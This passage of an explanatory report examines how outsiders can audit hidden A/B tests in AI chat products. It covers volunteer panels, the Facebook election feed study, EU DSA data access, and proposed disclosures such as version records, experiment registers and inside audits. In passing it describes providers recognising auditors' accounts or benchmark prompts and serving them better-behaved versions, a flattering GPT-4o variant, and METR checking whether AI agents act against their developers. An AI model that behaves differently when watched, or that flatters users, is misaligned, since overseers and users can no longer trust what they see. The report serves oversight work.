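Volunteers can donate logs of past conversations, as Ben Vanik did with 6,852 Claude Code sessions, or send an auditor's prompts from their own accounts. Old logs can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and they record behavior from before a complaint or a fix. But people rarely ask identical questions, so differences between their logs are hard to interpret. If volunteers all send the same prompts, an auditor can compare variation within and between accounts, as in the ibuprofen example.

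Logs carry a much greater privacy risk than answers to set prompts. A record of chatbot conversations may include a diagnosis, an employer's secrets or messages about other people who never agreed to take part. Removing names doesn't help much if the conversation itself identifies the person. Answers to set prompts are safer, particularly in chats without memory, because software on the volunteer's computer can score them and send the auditor only the counts. A count such as 16 failures out of 25 reveals almost nothing about a person. But nobody can check the scoring later from counts alone, so some volunteers should agree to share their full answers.

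Panels are also expensive to recruit, and an auditor can't study kinds of users who don't join, according to Morosini and colleagues. Hannak and colleagues paid their 300 participants only about $300 in total, but that covered a single session of about 45 minutes. Volunteers differ in location, subscription and history, and the effects of these differences can be mistaken for bucketing. An extension that collects answers automatically may break a product's terms even though the accounts are real.

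### Checking whether test accounts get special treatment

A provider that knows which accounts belong to an auditor can manually exclude them from every experiment. Comparing the auditor's accounts with one another would not reveal this because they would all show the same behavior, and the auditor might conclude that no A/B test was running.

A provider could also recognize the auditor's questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that detect benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model while using a cheaper one for everything else. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team acknowledges the same weakness in its own method, which sends the letter "x" every hour, something almost no ordinary customer does. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that a provider can't distinguish from normal traffic. Donated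 logs are a good source of such prompts, if the volunteers agree and the auditor removes personal details.

Donated logs and volunteers' answers also come from accounts that the provider has no reason to single out. The auditor can take a question from a recent log, or agree on one with the volunteers, and send it from the test accounts on the same day. Suppose 30 of 200 volunteers get a dangerous answer and none of 20 test accounts do. If the provider treated all 220 accounts alike, there would still be about a 5% chance that no test account got a dangerous answer, so this result would justify only further investigation. With 40 test accounts and still no dangerous answers, the chance would fall to about 0.3%.

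For this calculation, each account counts once, however many times it repeats the question. The volunteers should also use the same plan as the auditor, in the same country, with memory off. Even then, a clear difference would not prove that the provider was hiding anything, because the auditor's accounts may be newer than the volunteers' and companies often limit experiments to new or long-standing customers. To rule this out, the auditor can ask some volunteers to open new accounts in their own names, and not tell the provider who those volunteers are until the test is over.

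## Access to platform data: the Facebook election study and EU law

Outside tests can show that two accounts get different versions of a product, but explaining the difference requires the company's records. Companies have sometimes opened these records to researchers voluntarily, and since October 2025 EU law has let approved researchers demand them. So far, researchers have mostly used both routes to study social media, where the most thoroughly argued case is a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

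### An experiment inside Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both platforms, agreed on generous terms to run experiments on its users with outside academics. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a research question or study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. It could not censor the findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the writing. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics, and that Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, followed the project as an independent observer.

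One of the experiments, in effect an A/B test that outsiders had helped to design, concerned the algorithm that ranks posts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the comparison group kept the default algorithmic feed.

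People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the default feed than in the chronological one, so the algorithm seemed to reduce people's exposure to misinformation.

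### Sixty-three emergency changes

For much of the study, however, Facebook's default feed was not the usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the feed, which it called "break the glass" measures, to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

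Most changes to a platform during an experiment do little harm, because random assignment exposes both groups to them equally. But many of these changes worked by moving posts down the ranking, which has no effect on a feed sorted by time. They therefore probably altered the comparison group's feed while leaving the chronological feed mostly unchanged.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using another dataset from Meta, which counts how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021 than in the months before and after.

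By a rough calculation, the emergency measures may account for between a fifth and nearly half of the 40.9% difference between the feeds. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is indexed to 100, the default feed's share was 59.1. If the measures cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 (59.1 / 0.76) without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. But the drop began on November 3, when 40 of the experiment's 91 days had passed. Applying the cut only to the remaining 51 days gives a gap of about 32%. In both cases, the default feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

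Even this range is uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. A surge of false claims about the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

Facebook also switched the changes off at different times. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One set demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Facebook withdrew it in early December and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6. Another targeted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and Facebook switched it off on November 30. The comparison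 group therefore had at least three versions of the default feed in three months: the usual one, one with the full set of measures, and one with some of them removed.

This makes the end of the drop, in March 2021, harder to explain. Several of the measures that Jackson describes were off for most of December. Others may have kept the share down, since Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) states that many stayed in place until the inauguration. Something else may also have changed. Meta gave the congressional committee a full list with dates, but the public has never seen it.

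### Who knew about the changes

Science, which had published the original study, printed the critique with an editorial and a reply from the study's authors. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them widely. The authors replied that their findings applied only to the ranking algorithm in use during the study, and that the original paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their conclusions.

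They are right about what the experiment measured. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and people with the default feed did see less untrustworthy content that autumn. But a reader in 2023 would have wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does, and a general warning about other algorithms doesn't make up for failing to mention that Facebook had changed this one during the study.

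The result on polarization is harder to correct. The critics argue that the paper may have overstated the case that algorithms don't contribute to polarization, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. If the emergency measures also removed inflammatory posts from the default feed, the two groups' feeds differed less in that respect than they normally would have, which would have made an effect on attitudes harder to find. But nobody has shown that the ordinary algorithm would have affected attitudes.

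Meta's critics and the study's defenders were still arguing in late 2025. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* complains that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and objects to academics relying on a platform's own classifications. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly deny that the project gave Meta control over how the researchers coded variables, but they agree with their critics that companies have too much power over access to data.

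Neither side has shown that Meta changed its feed to influence the study, and the company had an obvious other reason to try to calm its platforms after the election. The arrangement was still weak, because Meta knew from the academics' preregistered plans what they would measure but had no duty to register changes to its own algorithm. A dated list of those changes would have let the researchers compare exposure before and after each one. A study of ChatGPT with and without memory would have the same problem if OpenAI quietly changed how memory works halfway through.

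Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by changing the feed themselves. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) describe an experiment that used a browser extension and language models to reorder participants' feeds. The researchers did not need the platform's help and knew exactly what they had altered, but they could not control which posts the platform sent to the browser.

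### What EU researchers may request

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to platform data, so they don't have to rely on a company's permission, but the right covers only the biggest services. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, currently 45 million people, and supervises them itself (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

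The simpler way covers data that are already publicly accessible, such as public posts. Under Article 40(12), a qualifying researcher applies directly to the company, which may provide the data through a content library or an API. Researchers at nonprofits can qualify too.

Internal data are available only to "vetted" researchers, who apply to a regulator. Their project must help identify or explain systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or it must help assess what the company does about them. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

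The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) contains the detailed rules. Recital 13 lists examples of data that researchers may request, among them data about testing new features before deployment, "including the results of A/B tests". It also lists data on what individual users saw and how they responded, and changelogs for content moderation systems.

Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe’s DSA*, commenting on a draft with the same wording, went too far in concluding that platforms would have to share data on their experiments. Recitals explain how to read a law but don't create duties, and a regulator must still approve each request as necessary and proportionate. The results of an A/B test may also be only averages for each arm. A researcher who wanted to know which arm a particular user was in would have to request that separately and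 justify receiving personal data.

Researchers must also describe the data they want, which is difficult if they don't know that a test took place. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data. These don't have to be complete, but researchers may also request data that isn't listed. For example, they could request every test of a chatbot's tone between March and May without naming any of them.

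Article 15 of the regulation is more directly relevant to the Facebook dispute. It requires a company to give vetted researchers any additional information they need to understand the data, such as changelogs. If this had applied in 2020, Guess and colleagues could have insisted on a list of the emergency changes. They still could not have forced Meta to run their experiment, because Article 40 gives researchers access to data, including the results of tests the company has already run, but does not let them order new tests.

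### Who decides, and how a company can object

The regulator in the EU country where the company is established decides on applications, normally within 80 working days, even if researchers submit them to the regulator in their own country. For many American companies, including OpenAI, the deciding regulator is Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets out how and by when to provide the data. It also publishes a summary, so other researchers can learn what kinds of data to ask for.

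The company can ask for changes on only two grounds: that it doesn't have access to the data, or that handing them over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It could often raise the second objection to sharing A/B test results, because they reveal its plans and what its users respond to. But according to recital 21, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal. They may instead justify stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyze the data inside a secure system without taking copies away.

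The regulator rules on the objection. A company that disagrees with the ruling can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline to take part, and the ruling stands if mediation fails. The deadlines allow up to 65 working days from the ruling to the end of mediation. With the initial 80, that makes 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting time spent on the objection or in court.

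Article 40 is too slow to help a reporter who wants to check a screenshot this week. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. A vetted researcher could at best have learned months later what the A/B test had shown, if OpenAI had kept the records.

### The Commission's own powers

The Commission can get data without going through the researchers' procedure, because Article 40 also requires designated companies to give it the data it needs to check that they are complying. If asked, they must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems. "Testing" should cover A/B tests of a recommendation algorithm, and the Commission could ask which users had which version on a given day.

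Other articles go further by letting the Commission demand documents, enter a company's premises, take copies of records and require explanations of its computer systems and algorithms. The Commission can also order access to databases, bring in outside experts and make a company preserve documents. The power to make a company preserve documents is particularly useful against undisclosed experiment arms, because the Commission can use it before it knows which experiment matters. A company can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaching the DSA and up to 1% for giving the Commission false information.

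The Commission can use these powers to establish who got which version much more reliably than it could with any number of test accounts. But the powers serve its investigations, which can take years, and the public may learn little until those end. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements in the same proceedings on December 3, 2026. Meta can still inspect the file and reply before any final decision.

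### Which AI products are covered

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the designation threshold of 45 million. The additional duties don't apply yet. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the deadline in January 2027.

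It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159 million figure counts users of its search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to treat the functions separately. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it can be argued that ordinary chat is one of these. If the Commission or a court disagreed, a vetted researcher might be able to get data on a test of ChatGPT's search results but not on one like the GPT-4o test, which concerned how it converses.

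The DSA can also cover AI features that are part of a service the Commission has already designated. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that in 2025 the Commission took the view that large AI models could be covered this way. Google treated its AI summaries as covered and submitted a risk assessment before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*.

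| AI product | Status in December 2026 | Can vetted researchers request data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Designated as a search engine on August 31 | Once the duties apply, around the new year, with ordinary chat in doubt |
| Google's AI Overviews | Part of Google Search, a designated service | Yes |
| Grok on X | Part of X, a designated service, and under investigation | Yes |
| Claude, Gemini's own app and Grok's own app | Not designated in their own right | No |

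The right to public data will probably matter less for chatbots than for social media, because a ChatGPT answer normally reaches one person in a private conversation, while strangers can read a public Facebook post. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that researchers will be entitled to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but that may amount to little more than conversations people have chosen to share. Auditors need vetted status to access the answers they most want, because those are internal data.

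### Requests in the first year

Before the new rules took effect, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed researchers who might use them. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* (2025) reports that 103 of these researchers planned to submit a total of 602 requests in the first 12 months. By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months in, regulators across the EU had received 49 requests, according to the European Commission (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. At that pace, regulators would receive around 90 requests in the first year.

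One of the first applications suggests why researchers might hesitate to apply. A team seeking TikTok data applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, for failing five of seven criteria, so the request never reached TikTok. In the regulator's view, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, had written too little about their commercial independence and had not shown that they could keep the data secure.

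Such rules help protect privacy, since the data may include what named people read and wrote. But a newsroom or small nonprofit would find them harder to meet than a university does. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also finds that significant legal, technical and organizational barriers remain.

The best-known request about an AI product came from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems. In the first week of the new rules, it asked for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Google is well placed to answer because it tested the feature on part of its search traffic. If it chose that part at random, it could compare clicks with and without overviews, which is the kind of result that recital 13 mentions.

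Coimisiún na Meán had not yet sent any company a reasoned request when the law firm Matheson described the Irish procedure in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* in mid-2026. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study AI Overviews. If so, AlgorithmWatch was among the first to receive such access, after waiting for much of a year.

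### Whether researchers get what users see

Researchers have used the public-data route for longer, so there is better evidence on whether companies supply everything they should. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compared what Instagram and TikTok showed users with what the platforms' research tools returned.

The researchers set up one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok, and used each to browse mainly political content. The Instagram account ran from July to November 2024, before the US election, and the TikTok account ran in January and February 2025, before the German election. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including data not shown on screen, and collected more than 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

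Researchers could reportedly get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, TikTok supplied 17% of the accompanying data fields and Meta supplied 42%.

The Instagram figure needs a caveat because Meta's library leaves out accounts with few followers, and Meta has lowered the follower minimum twice. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many posts in their test feed each minimum would exclude.

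| Minimum number of followers | Introduced | Posts excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | Before the study | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 11, 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 10, 2025 | 2.47% |

The reported 50% matches the oldest rule almost exactly, although Meta had replaced that rule before the researchers searched its library. Someone who repeated the comparison today would probably find many more of the posts. The table still shows how much a company can change what its platform appears to contain by adjusting one number. With a minimum of 25,000 followers, a researcher would have missed nearly half of what the algorithm recommended to this account.

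Most of the missing quarter of TikTok videos may no longer have existed. By March 4, 2025, 77% of the collected videos were still online, but the share was 54% for political videos and 79% for the others. Depending on the date of the check, between a third and two-fifths of the missing videos had passed 100,000 plays. A researcher who relied on TikTok's tool would therefore have studied a feed with much of its political content removed, and could not have told from the tool why any video was missing.

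TikTok also requires users of its research tool to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has since disappeared. Meta has a similar rule. This is a serious problem for auditors, because when a company fixes a failure, researchers must also delete their copies of it. Vetted researchers are better protected, because a company may not impose such deletion duties on them unless the regulator has included those duties in the reasoned request.

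Deletion doesn't explain every gap. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) tested the API with videos from data that users had donated, and it returned nothing for one in eight. The missing videos included advertisements and some of TikTok's own official videos, and the authors could find no reason for the omissions. They began checking ten such videos every day, including one from Taylor Swift's account.

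The missing data fields matter more for the study of A/B tests, because without them a researcher can see that a post exists but not how the platform treated it. For a single Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields, while Meta's research API supplied 100 of them. Some of the omitted fields appear to record whether Instagram had limited the spread of a post or detected AI-generated content in it. Meta doesn't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to guess their meanings from their names.

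The audit used only one account per platform, so it could also have missed other test arms. If Instagram had been testing a feed with more posts from small accounts, the share of posts missing from the research tool could have been quite different for another user on the same day.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers enough access to public data. It had already preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures and gave them incomplete data.

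The same comparison would be worth making for ChatGPT once its new duties apply. An auditor could save the technical data sent with ChatGPT's answers, which revealed the rerouting of emotional messages, and check whether OpenAI's records for vetted researchers include it. It is uncertain whether researchers could also claim this data as public. Bekavac and Mayer count everything a platform sends to the browser as public, but the DSA doesn't define the term, and so far companies have largely decided for themselves what it covers.

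## What AI companies could disclose and open to testers

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain company records, but the process takes months and covers few AI products. Companies could make outside testing easier much sooner by labeling their answers, publishing their experiments and giving testers better accounts. They could also promise not to punish testers, and let auditors inspect what outsiders can't see.

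### A version record on every response

Facchini wants every API response to state which model produced it. In a chat product, the record would also have to cover the instructions, filters and experiments around the model. Users could open it from a menu under the answer and include its number in a screenshot. It might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it would help settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
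| Record number | A new random number for each answer | Which answer a complaint is about |
| Time and app | 14:02 UTC, version 7.1 of the phone app | Whether the answer came before or after a fix |
| Model requested and model used | GPT-4o requested, safety model used | Whether a router switched models |
| System prompt | A short code calculated from the text | Whether two users had the same hidden instructions |
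| Experiment arms | "Maple", "Harbor" | Whether two users were in the same arms |
| Settings and rules | Medium effort, free plan, adult version | Whether a rule treated two users differently |
| Personal context | Memory used | Whether a user's history could explain the answer |
| Filters | None applied | Whether a filter changed or blocked the answer |

Two people with contradictory answers could compare records and see in a minute where their versions differed.

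Companies already produce parts of this record. Their APIs commonly return a model name, and in 2023 OpenAI added a "system fingerprint", a code meant to change when the company alters the setup behind a model. The name alone isn't enough, since Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1 behaved differently after five weeks under the same name.

The record can't show how many other people got the same version, or reveal a fault that the company doesn't know about. In August 2025, a field for server type could have exposed Anthropic's routing error, but no field would have shown the fault in how Google's chips picked the next word.

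A code name such as "Maple" shouldn't spoil an experiment by itself, but users could compare answers online and work out that people in Maple get shorter ones. For tests where this matters, the record could show only the experiment's number until the experiment ends, and then add the arms.

A full list of arms would also create a privacy problem. Twenty independent tests with two arms each have more than a million possible combinations, so the list could identify an account almost as well as a name. Anyone could then link screenshots one person posted under different pseudonyms. To prevent this, the company could show the list only to the account's owner and put only the random record number on the screenshot.

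Storing a record for each answer would not cost much. ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts every day, according to Wang and colleagues. At 500 bytes per record, three billion answers would take up 1.5 terabytes a day. Companies already store which users saw which arm of a test.

### Checking that the record is true

A company could attach a digital signature to each answer and its record. Only the company can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, and it will no longer match if someone alters the text. Signatures would have helped the public check Google's claim in May 2024 that many AI Overview screenshots were fakes. A signature stops a company from later disowning a record, but it doesn't prove that the record is accurate.

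Providers can go further by using cryptography to prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly that doesn't reveal the secret numbers in it. The provider first commits to a particular model, roughly by publishing a sealed fingerprint of its weights, and can then prove that a given answer came from that model. Anthropic notes that users can't check this today, and that a routing service trying to save money or an attacker might substitute a different model.

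Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving an answer at 70 to 95 times the cost of an ordinary answer. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only some of their parts for each word.) Proving every answer is therefore too expensive for now. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 10% to the computing bill and could still deter cheating if the provider had to commit to its answers before learning which ones it must prove.

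A proof that an answer came from a certain model doesn't show whether other users got a different model. To show that, the company would have to commit to a model and system prompt for every test arm and publish the list of arms.

### Change logs and published system prompts

A change log gives everyone the same dated list of what a company has altered. OpenAI keeps one for its models, though it has left out some changes. Facchini examined 43 passages from six companies' documentation and contracts to see what the companies promise about changes.

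| Company | Minimum notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened in the cases Facchini studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, and all let the company change or discontinue the service. The notice periods appear in documentation that a company can rewrite at any time.

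Four of the companies offer "pinned" model names, which are supposed to stand for one fixed version. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will stay fixed, and its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. A company can easily run an A/B test in any of those layers. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, 2026, after nearly three weeks offline, with the same weights but a new safety filter.

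Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. Outsiders can check published prompts for such changes, as long as the company updates the public copy whenever it updates the real one.

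A published prompt can mislead if the company says it applies to every user while some users get a different one. It also covers only one layer of the product. But with official, dated copies, Wang and colleagues would not have had to wonder whether the prompts they copied were complete and current.

Unofficial copies of system prompts already circulate, so keeping a prompt secret may do less than companies expect to stop people from getting around safeguards. A company that still wants to withhold a few lines about weapons could publish the rest of the prompt with a cryptographic hash of the full text. Outsiders could then tell when the hidden lines changed, and an auditor could later confirm what they contained.

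### A register of experiments

Change logs normally cover changes that everyone gets. AI companies could also publish a register of experiments, listing each one's dates, purpose and measures of success, the products, plans and countries involved, and the share of users in each arm. No AI company appears to publish one. A useful register would include only tests that change the model, system prompt, memory, routing, reasoning effort or safeguards.

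Anthropic could have disclosed its plan mode test in a few lines, stating that it ran in Claude Code in March 2026, had three arms with increasingly short plans, included a few thousand users in the strictest arm, and used cost per session as the main measure. Developers could then have learned that their colleagues might be getting different plans without reverse-engineering the program.

The list of measures could be the most valuable part. If OpenAI had published one for HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, outsiders would have seen that sycophancy wasn't on it, and somebody might have asked why before the release. Knowing the share of users in each arm would let testers work out in advance how many accounts they needed to reach every arm.

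Competitors would read the register too. US rules for medical trials address a similar problem. Companies must register most drug trials within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and must usually report results within a year of finishing the main measurements. But the public registry withholds entries for new medical devices until regulators clear them. An AI company could file an entry with a regulator on the first day of a test and publish it 90 days after the test ends. The delay would protect most product plans and keep users from learning about the test while it was running. Reporters could not see the entry during the test, but the regulator could look it up at once.

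After a test, companies that assign users by hashing could also publish the salt and the bucket numbers for each arm. Users who knew their account ID could then calculate which arm they had been in, without the company publishing anything about them. If the company had published a hash of the salt and bucket list on the first day, it could not change either later without being detected. The calculation would be wrong for accounts that the company had placed by hand or excluded by a rule, so the register should also state those rules.

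Even a complete register wouldn't show how any arm behaves. It would also omit changes the company had not classified as experiments, and all accidental changes.

### Accounts that testers can place in any arm

With a register and an account that can be moved between arms, a tester could try each version directly, using one account instead of the 149 needed for a good chance of finding an arm with 2% of users. Experiment platforms such as Statsig already let a company put a chosen ID into any arm, so the main work would be deciding who may switch arms. The closest example so far is the setting Anthropic provided for a Claude Code rollout, which let anyone turn a new Windows tool on or off.

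A tester doesn't need to try every combination of arms. With ten two-arm tests, checking the default version and each change by itself takes 11 setups, and checking every pair of changes takes 45 more. These setups would miss a failure that appears only when three particular changes coincide, but such failures are probably rare.

With an account that can be switched between age groups, an adult researcher could test both the adult and teen versions of ChatGPT without posing as a teenager. These tests would not measure how many real teenagers the system fails to identify. If the account could also be switched between countries, testers would not need VPNs, which may not hide their location from the product. A regulator could check all 162 combinations of Grok's variants, subscriptions and EU countries from one office. These checks would show whether the intended fix works in each country,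 but not whether the rollout had stopped before reaching the last 2% of users.

Testers also need a faster way to send questions to the chat product. Wang and colleagues used an automated browser, and have released their tool. This method was so slow that they cut their question set from 28,659 to 858. At their limit of 150 queries every three hours, one account would need about 17 hours to run the short set once and 24 days to run the full one, and they ran everything five times. They call tests of the chat products "brittle and difficult to reproduce", because a redesign of the page can break the browser script.

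A company could instead offer an API that sends requests through the same steps as ordinary messages, including the system prompt, the router and the filters. The company would have to keep the API identical to the product, and testers should check this by also sending some of their questions from ordinary accounts. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the API results don't represent what users get.

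This remedy is also the most vulnerable to special treatment of known testers, since the company knows which accounts it has handed out. It could give them a better-behaved copy of a bad arm. Testers could check for this by comparing their results with those of volunteers whose version records place them in the same arm. Companies also have a legitimate worry that competitors could use the accounts to get quick access to every unreleased version. Limiting the accounts to vetted researchers who agree to delay publication would reduce that risk but exclude most journalists.

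### Legal protection and better flaw reports

Wang and colleagues warn that other researchers could face legal or practical barriers if they repeat the study, because terms of service may forbid automated browsers. A company can also close the accounts of people who find problems with its product.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing, provided the researchers follow rules for disclosing what they find. To prevent misuse of the protection against suspension, the paper suggests letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

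*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing. The protection would depend on following established practices, so that it doesn't leave a gap in liability when testers do real harm. Some such condition seems necessary, because an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher. But the protection is of little use to a company's critics if the company alone decides who acted in good faith.

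*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws that testers find, modeled on the reports that security researchers file about software bugs. It includes the system's version, the time and a session ID, so that the company can open the original session and see which test arm, server and system prompt the user had. If the company instead repeated the prompt on an engineer's account, it might get a different arm.

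Looking up a session means reading someone's conversation, and privacy rules often prevented Anthropic's engineers from doing this during the server bugs of August 2025. The company could treat a user's report as permission to open only the reported conversation. It would also have to keep the session's technical record long enough for the user to notice a problem and report it, though it could delete the conversation earlier if the user wished.

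The company should then tell the reporter, for publication, whether the session was genuine, whether the user was in an experiment, roughly what share of users had the same version, and when it ended. A flaw report doesn't force a company to answer so fully. It also covers only failures that somebody notices and chooses to report, which a teenager who is content with the adult version of ChatGPT is unlikely to do.

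### Audits with inside access

Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure alone can't establish trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. They want independent auditors to examine internal records, interview staff and verify companies' claims about safety and security.

They describe four "AI Assurance Levels". The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI developers. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

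One part of their proposal suits A/B tests well. Auditors would continuously monitor fast-changing things such as API behavior and configuration, and would attach conditions to their conclusions so that a finding lapses when the system it describes changes. They dismiss audits that don't do this as "stale PDFs". Auditors would also examine social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which would cover an arm like HH.

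An auditor with access to the logs could find a small arm far more easily than an outsider could. In a random sample of 10,000 answers, an arm that produced 0.1% of all answers would appear about ten times. The auditor needs no test accounts, and the company can't give the auditor special treatment because the answers went to ordinary users. The auditor could extract the version records automatically, without reading any conversations, and then test each arm with prepared questions.

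The logs might be incomplete, by accident or design. To check, an auditor could ask a few hundred volunteers for the record numbers of recent answers and look each one up. If the company had removed 2% of its users from the logs, 300 randomly chosen volunteers would almost certainly include at least one of them.

Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to their models, though so far for purposes other than studying how model behavior differs between customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes.

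On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and with Accenture. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

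Such access depends on the company's consent. A month earlier, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Outside experts responded to these offers with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

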